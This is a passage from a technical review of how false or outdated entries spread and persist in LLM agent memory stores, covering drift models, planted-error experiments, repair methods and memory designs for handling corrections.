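$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

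Here γ_eff(*f*) is the copy probability averaged over the samples that a store with false share *f* could produce. The false share grows if the proportion of falsehoods among the agent's new entries is higher than *f*, and shrinks if it is lower.

In a large store that is half false, most samples of eight entries contain three, four or five false ones. Based on the measured curves, Gemma would give a false answer about 7 percent of the time, so the store would improve, while Qwen would do so about 55 percent of the time, so the store would slowly get worse. Because the model divides by *n*, each answer matters less as the store grows. Gemma's next answer would lower the false share by an average of about 0.4 percentage points with 100 entries and about 0.04 points with 1,000.

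The threshold 1/*k* comes from the case in which false entries are rare. A sample of *k* entries then contains one false entry with a probability of about *kf*, and hardly ever contains two. The agent therefore writes falsehoods at a rate of about *kf* · γ(1/*k*). This is greater than *f* if

$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

With eight entries retrieved per step, a rare falsehood spreads if the agent repeats it more than 12.5 percent of the time when it appears alongside seven true entries. With twenty entries per step, the threshold drops to 5 percent, because the agent retrieves each false entry more often. Retrieving more entries is therefore safer only if the extra true entries reduce the rate of repetition by a larger percentage than the threshold falls.

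### The ceiling

Since no entry ever leaves the store, the true entries that were there at the start are still there at the end. This limits how false the store can become. If it begins with nine false entries and one true one, and all 150 answers are false, it ends with 9 + 150 = 159 false entries out of 160:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{159}{160} = 0.994$$

The 1 in the formula stands for the single true entry at the start. If the store started with nine true entries and one false one, the ceiling after 150 false answers would be 151/160, or 94 percent.

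True entries that survive have little influence, however. When one entry in 160 is true, a random sample of eight contains it only 5 percent of the time, and then it appears beside seven false ones. To measure the gap between what a store holds and what the agent answers, Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90 percent false and drew eight separate samples from each. Across four models, a single answer was correct 13 to 23 percent of the time, but at least one of the eight answers was correct for 63 to 75 percent of the questions. A wrong answer from an append-only store therefore does not show that the store has lost the fact. Asking again with a different sample may produce the right answer, although someone still has to recognize it.

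An operator can lower the ceiling by adding entries that someone has checked. With *R* verified entries and *W* answers by the agent, it becomes

$$f_{\max}(R) = \frac{n_{\text{false}}(0) + W}{n_0 + W + R} = \frac{9 + 150}{10 + 150 + R}$$

where *n*₀ is the number of entries at the start and n_false(0) the number of those that are false.

| Verified entries *R* | Highest possible false share |
|---|---|
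| 0 | 159/160 = 99% |
| 15 | 159/175 = 91% |
| 45 | 159/205 = 78% |
| 148 | 159/308 = 52% |

The operator would need 158 verified entries, more than one for every answer the agent writes, to guarantee that at most half the store is false. Fewer verified entries can't guarantee this, so they have to work by changing what the agent writes.

### Where the runs ended

The five models completed 220 runs that started from stores that were 90 percent false. Of these runs, 39 ended with a false share of 31 percent or less, and 173 ended above 51 percent, many of them close to the ceiling. Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been spread evenly.

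The final share averaged 79 percent, but this is not typical of the runs, since only 18 of the 220 ended within ten percentage points of it. The median was 98 percent, and 150 runs ended within ten points of that.

Runs that start alike can end very differently. In each of two Gemma runs, the first sample contained seven false entries and one true one. In one run, the model first answered with the true figure, went on to give it 148 times in 150 steps, and finished with a store that was 7 percent false. In the other, it first gave the false figure and never wrote the true one.

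To test whether the copy probability explains these outcomes, Chen and colleagues replaced each language model with a random rule that gave false answers at the measured rates. The simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within nine percentage points of the real share for every model. The curve must be measured on many topics, though. With three topics instead of 44, the simulation predicted that 9 percent of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68 percent did.

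Other results suggest that one curve per model is still too simple. When Gemma started from stores that were half false, 15 of 20 ended mostly false, although the calculation above predicts that Gemma would clean them up. So did 10 of 20 stores that started with one false entry out of ten. The prediction was probably wrong because the middle of Gemma's curve comes mainly from runs that were already becoming clean, and so from topics on which the model favoured the truth. In a separate experiment with nine topics, averaged across the five models, stores stayed mostly false for four topics and became mostly clean for the other five. Topic accounted for 69 percent of the variation in that experiment and model for 14 percent.

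The early steps seem to determine the outcome, but nobody has explained why. Whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the final outcome in twelve of the first fifteen runs. Chen and colleagues first attributed this to the small size of the store, where each answer counts for more. They ruled that out by calculating that the steps are large enough to leave both outcomes possible until about step 49.

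### Real facts and larger models

A model can't know the revenue of an invented company, so it is reasonable for it to favor nine entries over one. To test models on facts they had some knowledge of, Chen and colleagues ran the loop on 36 real places and their capitals, with another real capital as the false answer. When all eight entries were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the one-third of facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for the one-third they knew best. On invented topics, the figure was 100 percent.

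Runs ended mostly false much less often when the models had prior knowledge of the facts. Of 360 such runs that began 90 percent false, 17 percent ended mostly false, compared with 76 percent of the runs on invented companies with the same two models, Granite and Ministral. The invented worlds therefore exaggerate the danger for facts that a model already knows. They are a better guide to the notes agents usually keep, such as whether order 17 has arrived, which no model could have learned in training.

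The threshold also held for real facts. In 360 runs that began with one false entry out of ten, comparing the copy probability with 1/8 gave the correct direction in 353. This evidence is limited because the copy probability came from the same runs, so the comparison was not a forecast. Also, only about 19 of these stores ended mostly false, so predicting that every store would improve would have been right nearly as often.

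Larger models were also affected. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half the runs with leading commercial models would end mostly false. But when the stores started out 90 percent false, all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o ended mostly false. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026. These runs also used invented topics, so they show how closely the models follow their notes when they have no other information.

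### When to verify, and a filter that backfires

Chen and colleagues tested four ways to keep a store clean. Their most useful result is that verified entries help more when they are added early, because a true entry changes a small store more than a large one. If an operator adds fifteen verified entries to the initial ten before the agent writes anything, the false share falls from 90 percent to 36 percent (9 of 25). If the operator adds them after the agent has written 150 false answers, the share falls only from 99 percent to 91 percent.

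In the experiment, each schedule used the same number of verified entries, and five models worked on three topics each. The table shows how many of the fifteen runs ended mostly false.

| Verified entries | All early | Spread evenly | All late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 45 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Without any verified entries, 7 of 15 runs ended mostly false, the same number as with 45 late verified entries. The team accidentally ran part of the experiment twice, and two of the rates changed by one run, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little. The effect of early verification was also smaller than the target the team had set beforehand. But the three schedules ranked in the same order with 44 topics and 220 runs per schedule.

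Each store in these experiments covers a single question, so "early" means early in the life of a topic. By the time of a year-end audit, the shop agent would already have repeated a false claim about an order many times.

The second method was a consistency gate, which stores an answer only if it agrees with the majority of the retrieved entries. It helped all five models when one entry in ten was false. When nine in ten were false, it made all five worse, and every store ended about 99 percent false, because the gate then rejects true answers and admits false ones. Even a model like Gemma, which can answer correctly when false entries outnumber true ones six to two, can no longer add its correct answer to the store. This gate is cruder than published filters such as ConsistencyGate, which the experiment did not test.

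The other two methods gave mixed results. Labelling each entry with its source made one model much less likely to copy falsehoods and another much more likely. Replacing one retrieved entry with the agent's own previous answer helped or did no harm in four of five models when most entries in the store were true, and had no clear effect when most were false.

### What similarity ranking changes

All the results so far depend on random sampling, but most agents rank entries by similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues ran the loop again, using a small embedding model to rank the entries. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent when one in ten entries was false at the start, but rose from 93 to 100 percent when nine in ten were.

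The ranking pushed each store further towards the side it started on. In a check of 59 consecutive steps, it returned the same eight entries every time, while random sampling never repeated a set. The agent kept adding answers that it never read, so most of the feedback was gone. The ranking also couldn't place true entries above false ones, because the question doesn't contain the figure and changing one digit in an entry hardly affects its similarity to the question. Two rankers based on matching words and letters couldn't do so either.

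This makes the percentages less reliable for a working agent. The ceiling still applies, because it depends only on entries never leaving the store. The drift depends on which entries the agent reads, and in a real store their wording, age and importance also affect that.

The model also gives every entry equal weight. Many agents attach a score to each stored episode, and if there is no outside check, a language model assigns it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) shows how these scores can strengthen errors even when retrieval ignores them. If an agent trusts a wrong entry twice as much because of its inflated score, the entry's influence doubles, although the agent retrieves it no more often. On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries, an agent whose memory contained wrong entries with inflated scores got 54.0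 percent right, slightly more than the 52.4 percent it got without memory. Correcting the inflated scores raised this to 56.9 percent.

### A store whose entries can be replaced

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory that doesn't grow with every episode. It has four slots for each task, which hold the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failed attempt that has proved most useful, and the latest failure. A new episode can replace the contents of a slot but can't add a fifth slot.

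Let *c* be the chance that a good slot becomes bad at one update, and λ the chance that a bad slot becomes good. (Yang and colleagues write γ for *c*, but it is not the copy probability.) If *p* is the probability that a slot is bad, its value after the next update is

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,p_t + c\,(1-p_t)$$

The first term covers bad slots that stay bad, and the second covers good slots that turn bad. In the long run the two kinds of change balance, so that *c*(1 − *p*) = λ*p*, which gives

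$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+\lambda}$$

Suppose *c* is 5 percent and λ is 20 percent. Then a fifth of the slots are bad in the long run, whatever the memory contained at the start. A bad entry lasts 1/λ = 5 updates on average and has about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. In an append-only store, it would survive all ten. Yang and colleagues prove these results as upper limits, which hold when *c* is no higher and λ no lower than assumed.

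Yang and colleagues did not measure either rate, because that would require running each task with and without a given entry to see whether it helped. They did test how long bad entries last. On a set of operating-system tasks, they blanked out the useful content of 10 percent of the entries after the first round but kept the titles, so that the agent would still retrieve them. After ten rounds, 0.15 percent of the entries in their system were blank, compared with 1.02 percent in MemRL, a system that keeps a separate entry for every episode. They saw new blank entries appear in MemRL, because an agent that retrieved one then stored another like it. The blank share in MemRL still fell, as it would if the growing store diluted the blank entries.

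A blank entry is easier to replace than a plausible falsehood, because it gives the agent nothing to act on. The analysis also uses "bad" to mean that an entry gets credit for successes it did not contribute to, which is different from being untrue. The formula applies to false entries only if new episodes tend to replace them with true ones. If the agent wrongly believes that its restocking tool is broken and stops using it, no such episode will occur, and λ for that belief is close to zero. Chen and colleagues' ceiling also depends on the last true entry always surviving in the store, but with replacement, a false entry may permanently overwrite the true one.

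## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

The replacement formula depends on how often bad entries turn good, a rate that Yang and colleagues did not measure. A researcher can observe such changes directly by planting a known error in a memory and checking it later. Two 2026 studies, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Jiang and colleagues, did this with conversational assistants.

### One error, four histories

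Xiao and colleagues built 144 15-turn conversations, 24 for each of six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile details and routines. For the third turn, a language model wrote a right and a wrong answer to the same question, worded as similarly as possible apart from the planted claim.

An assistant's answer has two effects on what follows. The program uses it to update the memory, and the user reads it before asking the next question. Another language model played the user, so the team could give the right answer to the memory and the wrong one to the user, or the reverse. Each conversation therefore continued in four versions. Applied to order 17, they might look like this:

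| Version | Memory receives | User reads | Possible next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "in transit" | "in transit" | "When will it get here?" |
| Error through memory | "arrived" | "in transit" | "When will it get here?" |
| Error through the user | "in transit" | "arrived" | "Which shelf do the cans go on?" |
| Both | "arrived" | "arrived" | "Which shelf do the cans go on?" |

Let *Y* be the share of conversations that show the error some number of turns later. Its first subscript stands for what the memory received and its second for what the user read, with *e* for the error and *c* for the correct answer. The effects are then

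$$\text{total} = Y_{ee} - Y_{cc}, \qquad \text{memory path} = Y_{ec} - Y_{cc}, \qquad \text{user path} = Y_{ce} - Y_{cc}$$

The error's total effect was usually about equal to, or smaller than, the sum of its effects through each path alone, so the two paths did little to reinforce each other.

At every turn, the team measured *Y* for the memory, the ordinary reply, the answer to a direct question, and the model's preference for the wrong answer over the right one. For the last measure, they divided the logarithm of each answer's probability by its length in tokens:

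$$Y_P = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{\log P(\text{wrong})}{\text{length of wrong}} - \frac{\log P(\text{right})}{\text{length of right}}\right]$$

A positive value means the model leans towards the wrong answer, even if it doesn't give that answer. One turn after the error, the total effect was 2.73 bits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.65 bits for OLMo3-7B-Instruct. On average, each token of the wrong answer had become 6.6 times as probable relative to the right answer for Qwen, and 3.1 times as probable for OLMo.

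The total effect on answers to direct questions started at 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo. This effect and the stored trace both lasted longer than the effect on ordinary replies. Most of the lasting effect on direct answers came through the memory path. Errors about preferences lasted longest in Qwen, mainly because they stayed in memory. Errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo, partly because they changed what the user asked next.

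The effect on memory started at exactly 1.0 because the team kept only conversations in which the wrong answer put the error into memory and the right answer did not. This left 125 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The results therefore describe errors that the program has already stored and don't show how often it stores them. Both models are also small, and twelve turns is short compared with the weeks that some agents run.

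A language model also judged whether each text contained the error. A second model, GLM-5.2, repeated all 35,280 judgments and gave the same answer 91.9 percent of the time. It found the error in fewer texts, but every total effect had the same direction as before, so the direction of the results is more certain than their size.

### Rewritten memory and separate entries

The results so far come from a memory that a language model rewrote after every turn, and the planted error gradually faded from it. Xiao and colleagues also tried a store of separate entries that never changes or removes an entry, and the error stayed in that store.

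The fading is the more informative result. Each rewrite gives the model a chance to drop or reword the error, so the error faded over a dozen turns even though nobody had told the model that anything was wrong.

However, the team compared the two designs only by whether the error was still stored, not by how often the assistant repeated it.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the rewritten memory still contains the right fact, because none of the four measures covers this. Suppose that rewriting removes everything about order 17, including the false claim in the damaged memory and the true one in the clean memory. The two assistants then behave alike and the measured effect is zero, although neither can say when the order arrived.

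*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows an error disappearing without being corrected. The agent acts in a text-based simulated world and rewrites its memory at every step. At one point, the memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewrite corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. That claim survived repeated observations of the empty pot, then became ambiguous and finally disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. The location became wrong again after it was corrected.

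Choi and colleagues selected this run after the fact, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Anyone who checked only the final memory would have found the claim about the pot gone and counted that as a success.

### Planted errors and control edits

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a planted error changes an answer at the end of a conversation. They used Mem-Gallery, a benchmark with 20 sets of long conversations that include images, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They started with questions the assistant answered correctly, then edited the records those answers relied on.

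In one conversation, the assistant said that keeping a warehouse near airports and bonded zones could cut lead time by 20–40 percent. The team planted an omission by changing the figure in the record to "a significant amount". When asked how much time the location could save, the assistant replied, "A significant amount." In other cases, the team planted a distortion by replacing the right value with a plausible wrong one.

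They kept an edit only if the original records alone were enough to answer the question, the edited ones were not, and other questions about the same part of the conversation could still be answered. The program then replayed the rest of the conversation, including every merge of old and new records. It did the same with a control edit, which usually reversed the order of the sentences.

A retrieval test shows why the controls matter. When the team moved two irrelevant records that resembled the question to the top of the search results, 8 percent of 320 answers became wrong. Moving up the two least similar records also made 8 percent wrong, so the test gives no evidence that the resemblance caused the errors. The team also examined 267 answers that had become wrong after a planted error. Correcting only the planted error fixed 209 of them. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred with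 the control edit, and three stayed wrong.

The table shows the results for errors in text records.

| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answers that quote the damaged record | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 130 | 65% | 62% | 28% | 3% |
| Distortion | 133 | 80% | 97% | 45% | 2% |
| Loss during a merge | 11 | 73% | 80% | 45% | 0% |

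Four-fifths of the distortions survived to the end of the conversation. When a distortion led to a wrong answer, the assistant nearly always quoted the damaged record as evidence, so a user who checked the quotation would have found that it supported the answer. When the assistant checked its own work, it missed two-thirds of the distortions that had misled it, unless someone told it that the answer was wrong.

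Omissions were more likely to disappear. The team tested whether an error was still there by asking the question again and showing the model only the records derived from the damaged one. For 35 percent of omissions, the error was gone, presumably because it was silently corrected during a later merge.

The damage depended on whether the assistant had another source for the fact. Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points over the control when the assistant had no other source, but by only 10 points when another record or an image still supported the right answer. Omissions raised it by 59 points without another source and by 5 points with one.

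The way the team sorted the cases exaggerates this contrast. They counted a case as having another source only if the assistant still answered correctly right after the edit. If a second record held the correct fact but the assistant followed the false one, they counted the case as having no other source. The result therefore shows that a second record that protects the answer at first usually continues to protect it, but not how often a second record protects the answer in the first place.

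Even so, it suggests a drawback of merging, because a memory that combines related records leaves fewer independent copies of a fact than one that keeps them apart. Separate entries might therefore protect more answers, though neither team tested this, and they also kept the error longer in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

### A fading error can still do harm

An error can cause harm before it disappears from memory. Even if the shop agent's false note about order 17 is gone by Thursday, the agent may already have promised the cans to a customer on Tuesday because of it. The promise remains, perhaps as a separate entry in memory.

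An error can also persist with little effect on the agent's answers. When the assistant had another source for the distorted fact, only 12 percent of distortions led to a wrong answer. A researcher has to test the agent's behaviour while an error is still stored to show that it is harmless. Once an error has faded, the researcher has to ask the agent for the true fact to show that the error was corrected.

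### Finding where an error began

A researcher who plants an error knows its source. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead studied errors that memory systems made on their own. They added code to four systems to record every operation with its input and output text. The records form a graph that links each piece of text to the operations that made or used it. The graphs average about 2,260 nodes, so people could inspect only parts of a graph at a time.

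For each wrong answer, the team looked for the earliest decisive faulty operation. This is an operation where everything before it worked, its own output was wrong, and correcting that output would have led to the right answer if every later step had also worked. Three people labelled each failure independently and discussed the cases that a majority vote didn't settle. They judged the last condition without rerunning the systems, because rerunning hundreds of steps takes a lot of compute and a later step might fail anyway. They ended up with 160 labelled failures, 40 from each system.

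Jiang and colleagues divided memory into only four stages, so they could replace each stage's output with a correct one and check whether the answer recovered. They traced 394 of their smaller assistant's 467 natural failures to a stage this way. Of those 394, 62 percent began before the answering stage: 34 percent in retrieval, 18 percent in writing and 10 percent in updating.

The source of an error also depends on the design. In Deng and colleagues' sample, a system that stored the original text made no extraction errors because it didn't extract facts, and a system that passed its whole memory to the model made no retrieval errors. A version of Mem0 that still updated and deleted memories failed in more varied ways. Some of its updates left the text of a memory unchanged but gave it a new date. In the shop, such an update could turn a correct record of a delivery into a wrong estimate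 of how long the supplier takes.

Language models are not yet good at finding the operation that caused an error. Given the right answer, GPT-5.4 named the faulty operation in 19 percent of cases when it read the log all at once, 38 percent when it followed the graph and 46 percent when it could search the log. Even imperfect diagnoses were useful. Using them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite raised Mem0's score on a benchmark of long conversations from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. Rewriting prompts without a diagnosis lowered it to 44.7 percent.

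### Repairing what the error has touched

Xiao and colleagues found that restoring only the dialogue, just before the third turn after the error, removed 27.5 percent of the error's remaining effect on answers to direct questions. Restoring the memory removed far more. They tested repairs only with Qwen and the rewritten memory. They also had a clean version to restore from, which a working agent usually lacks.

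Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tried to repair agents without a clean copy. They planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. Deleting every memory the agent had retrieved fixed 34 percent of the tasks, and emptying the whole memory store fixed 41 percent. They argue that removing a fault does not by itself restore the agent's state.

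The paper's own method uses a record of what each step relied on. It deletes the faulty memory, finds the claims and actions that depended on it, and reruns those that the answer needs. This fixed 85 percent of the tasks. But when the team repeated the last request with the repaired memory, the failure returned in 27 percent of the fixed tasks. Among those where the fault was an outdated memory, which should have been deleted or updated earlier, it returned in 78 percent. Rerunning almost every step reduced the overall rate from 27 to 7 percent, but took about four times as many calls to the model.

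## Stores that hold both a false fact and its correction

In the repair experiments, each method was given the faulty memory to fix. A working agent usually learns a new fact without being told which old memory is wrong. If its store only adds entries, the old fact stays alongside the new one, and every later search has to return the correct one.

Suppose the shop's supplier delivers in two days, and the agent notes this after each of nine orders. The supplier then moves its warehouse, deliveries start taking five days, and the agent writes that down once. The nine old notes were true when the agent wrote them but are now false.

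### Why a similarity search can't pick the correction

As with order 17, a similarity score doesn't depend on whether a note is true or when it was written. Notes that differ only in "two days" or "five days" have nearly the same embedding, so they score about the same against the question "How long does the supplier take?"

A program might catch the conflict earlier by comparing each new note with the stored ones. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 pairs of sentences. Pairs that contradicted each other had an average cosine similarity of 0.812, slightly higher than the 0.800 for pairs that said the same thing, because changing a value alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. At most two-thirds of the pairs the program flagged as repeats were repeats, whatever similarity cut-off it used. Only 22 of the pairs were contradictions, so the exact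 figures are uncertain.

In *MATCHA*, Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness while studying how to score a model's answers against a reference text. One reference stated that caffeine does not affect growth. A common embedding model gave 81 to a sentence that agreed and 77 to one claiming that coffee stunts growth. Across a set of questions, correct answers averaged 71 and incorrect ones 63. Contradiction therefore lowers embedding scores slightly, but too little to judge a single pair. Li and colleagues trained a scorer on contradictions, which widened the gap to 63 for correct answers and 16 for incorrect ones. A memory system could use such a scorer to detect that two notes disagree, but not to determine which one is out of date.

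The problem also affects real facts. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) took 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, and stored each version as a separate statement. For questions about the current value, a cosine search ranked an outdated version first 53 percent of the time and the current version first 46 percent of the time. Each fact had only about two values, so the search did no better than chance.

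### One correction and nine old copies

Repetition makes this worse. If *m* old notes and one new note match the question equally well, and the search breaks ties at random, the chance that the new note is among the *k* retrieved is

$$P = \frac{k}{m+1}$$

For the nine old notes about the supplier, this gives:

| Notes retrieved | Chance of including the correction | What the agent reads if it is included |
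|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | the correction alone |
| 3 | 30% | 2 old notes, 1 new |
| 5 | 50% | 4 old notes, 1 new |
| 10 | 100% | 9 old notes, 1 new |

An agent that retrieves three of the ten notes will most likely miss the correction and read only the false figure of two days. If it retrieves all ten, it will see the correction alongside nine notes that give the false figure. This imbalance matters because Chen and colleagues found that a model is more likely to repeat a falsehood when more of the retrieved entries state it.

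Further deliveries help only slowly. Once the agent has written three notes with the five-day figure, they make up at least two of the three retrieved entries 13 percent of the time. It takes nine such notes to reach 50 percent. Corrections may fare worse in a real search than in this calculation, because a real search tends to return the same entries for the same question, so a correction that misses the top three once may miss it every time.

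### When the model reads both values

Sorting the results by date usually puts the current value first, but the old value stays in the context window and can still make answers less accurate. When Murshed's program took the two most similar statements and put the newer one first, the current value came first for 92.5 percent of the questions. Murshed also compared two memories that returned the same top statement for every question, where only one of them also returned old versions further down. When the statements carried no dates, the old versions lowered one answering model's accuracy by 30 percentage points and another's by 66. For one of the two models, sorting by date led to worse answers than leaving the order alone. A test that checked only the top result would not have detected either effect.

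Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information makes newer information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with lists in which 46 categories kept changing value. The value for "visual art", for example, might go from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat, with changes to other categories in between. The model then had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 values as between 3 and 30. Most errors were earlier values of the same category until the lists became very long, when models also began to invent values. Telling the models to forget the earlier values helped very little.

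Longer lists also mean more text, so Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy was below 5 percent when it had to report all 46.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with three values per category to 3 percent with 300. Models varied widely. OpenAI's o1 recalled the first value perfectly even with 300 values but ranked 35th at recalling the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the latest value nearly as well as the first. Stronger models have come out since.

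A single correction to a fact is therefore a small problem if the model can identify the newer version. The danger is greater for a value that changes every day, such as a stock count. These lists also presented the values in order, whereas a similarity search can return them in any order. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on how memory biases answers, an outdated preference could still influence an agent's recommendation even after the agent had acknowledged the update.

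### When memory is worse than no memory

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when stored experience becomes completely wrong. A simulated agent had to choose a suitable tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. In the third phase, a different tool worked, and the agent was not told of the change. The agent used fixed rules in place of a language model, so the results compare memory designs but do not show how a model weighs conflicting notes. The table shows the success rate in that phase, first in a simulation and then with real files and software tools.

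| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Emptied after a detected failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Last-write-wins keeps only the newest value under each key, so it should have replaced the entry for the old tool. But in this test the program stored only successes. The old entry led the agent to try the old tool, the attempt failed, and the program wrote nothing, so the entry stayed. Only a success with the new tool could replace the entry, and the entry made that success less likely.

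Last-write-wins worked well when the correction arrived as a plain statement. On a benchmark of changing facts, with a language model giving the answers, it scored 0.890, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 0.583.

TEPA also learns from failures. It counts how often an entry has been supported (*s*) and contradicted (*f*), and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

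The program retires an entry (moves it to an archive outside normal search) if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures before the program retired it. So the program also retires an entry if fewer than 34 percent of its recent uses succeeded, as long as there are at least three recent uses. If it looks at the last three, two failures are enough. TEPA's score of 0.950 means an average of two failures in the 40 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues report that most of the failures came just after the change.

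They also work out when a memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the search returns an outdated value and η the chance that the agent then follows it. Keeping the old value costs at least ξη in accuracy, compared with a memory that has retired it. The memory is worse than none if

$$\xi\eta > b$$

where *b* is the benefit from whatever current information it also returns. In Murshed's test, the top five results of the cosine search contained both an old and a current value for 97 percent of the questions. If an agent followed the old value 30 percent of the time, it would lose about 29 percentage points, and the rest of its memory would have to make up for that.

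An agent that retires old entries may still do no better than one without memory. In a test with changing user preferences, an agent with append-only memory scored 0.138 after the preferences reversed, while an agent without memory scored 0.837. A version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them avoided such a low score, but over the whole test it did no better than the agent without memory.

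### Overwriting, dating and retiring

A program that overwrites has to detect when two statements concern the same fact. When every statement used full names, Murshed's program could match them exactly. It ranked the current value first for 97 percent of the questions and never returned an old value beside it. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the score fell to 17 percent because the program filed most new values as separate facts. A program that overwrote any sufficiently similar statement dropped from 86 to 51 percent. A program with a list of alternative names reached 78 percent. Some of this loss occurred because short names also make search harder. Even a program that always matched statements correctly would have reached only 83 percent.

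*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) reports that none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when each fact had a key, but 70 percent did when the program ignored the keys. The 70 percent figure may be high because the test deliberately changed four-fifths of the facts. The only errors that remained with keys were facts about the wrong person, all of which came from ambiguous questions.

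A second approach keeps the old fact and records when it held. The memory service Zep does this with a graph engine called Graphiti. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Graphiti tracks when a fact was true in the world (valid time) and when the store recorded it (transaction time). The fact that the supplier delivers in two days would get an end date in valid time. The claim that order 17 arrived on Monday was never true, and a store with two timelines can show this by ending the record and giving the claim no valid time. The single timestamp on a Smallville memory could not show this, because it applies to the memory and not to the fact, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out.

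The dates help only if the search uses them. Murshed found that Graphiti marked old facts as invalid when new ones came in, but that its default search ignored the marks. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, searches that filtered by validity returned no outdated values, while comparable searches without the filter returned them for 78 to 80 percent of the questions.

Retiring a fact applies that filter by default. Yadav's own system, MemStrata, splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, MemStrata retires the old one without computing a similarity score or calling a language model. On four small sets of software changes, such as renamed functions, MemStrata answered 95 to 100 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 20 to 43 percent for ordinary similarity search. When the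 model had to answer, it gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary search and at most 3 percent with MemStrata.

The test suited the system because every statement followed a template that the program could split cleanly. Yadav acknowledges that extracting facts from ordinary prose is harder. Simply showing the model the date of each entry might also have narrowed the gap, but the comparison did not test this.

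### When the correction is wrong

All three approaches treat the newer statement as true. If deliveries take five days, but the agent rereads an old email and records two days as a correction, all three will treat the wrong figure as true.

| Design | What happens to the true value | How it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | It stays in the search beside the false one | The search may return it without any repair |
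| Overwriting | It is gone | The agent has to observe it again or find it in another record |
| Dated facts | It gets a false end date | Someone has to search past values and correct the dates |
| Retirement | It moves to the archive | Someone restores it, or new evidence supports it again |

Append-only memory does best when one mistaken note contradicts many correct ones, because a search often misses the single note. If nine notes have the correct figure of five days and one has two days by mistake, a search that returns three of the ten at random leaves out the mistake 70 percent of the time. Append-only memory does badly with a good correction for the same reason.

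The less evidence a program requires before changing a fact, the more easily a false correction gets in. MemStrata retires a fact as soon as one statement contradicts it. TEPA waits for repeated failures and needs three supporting observations before it proposes a new value, so a single misreading would do less harm, but it keeps acting on an outdated entry for longer. TEPA also depends on having the right keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the keys, its success after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777.

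A correct new fact can also lead the program to change the wrong entry. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a design that edits stored facts whenever a new one arrives, and found that with a smaller language model it changed a neighbouring fact as well as the outdated one. If the program overwrites entries, that damage is permanent. If it dates facts and keeps the old versions, someone who notices the mistake can undo it.

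APEX-MEM, one of several designs listed in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), keeps every entry and resolves conflicts only when a question comes in. A wrong choice then affects only one answer and leaves the store unchanged, but the agent has to resolve the same conflict again every time a question involves it.

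## Whether agents believe their notes or fresh observations

The designs above settle disagreements between entries in memory, but an agent can also check an entry against what it observes. Suppose the shop agent retrieves "Order 17 has arrived", then lists what is in the stockroom and finds no cans. The false entry does no harm if the agent believes the stockroom listing, but if it believes the entry, it may promise a customer cans that it doesn't have. Under any memory design, the damage an error does therefore depends on whether the agent checks what it retrieves, and on which it believes when the entry and the observation disagree.

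### Three different conflicts

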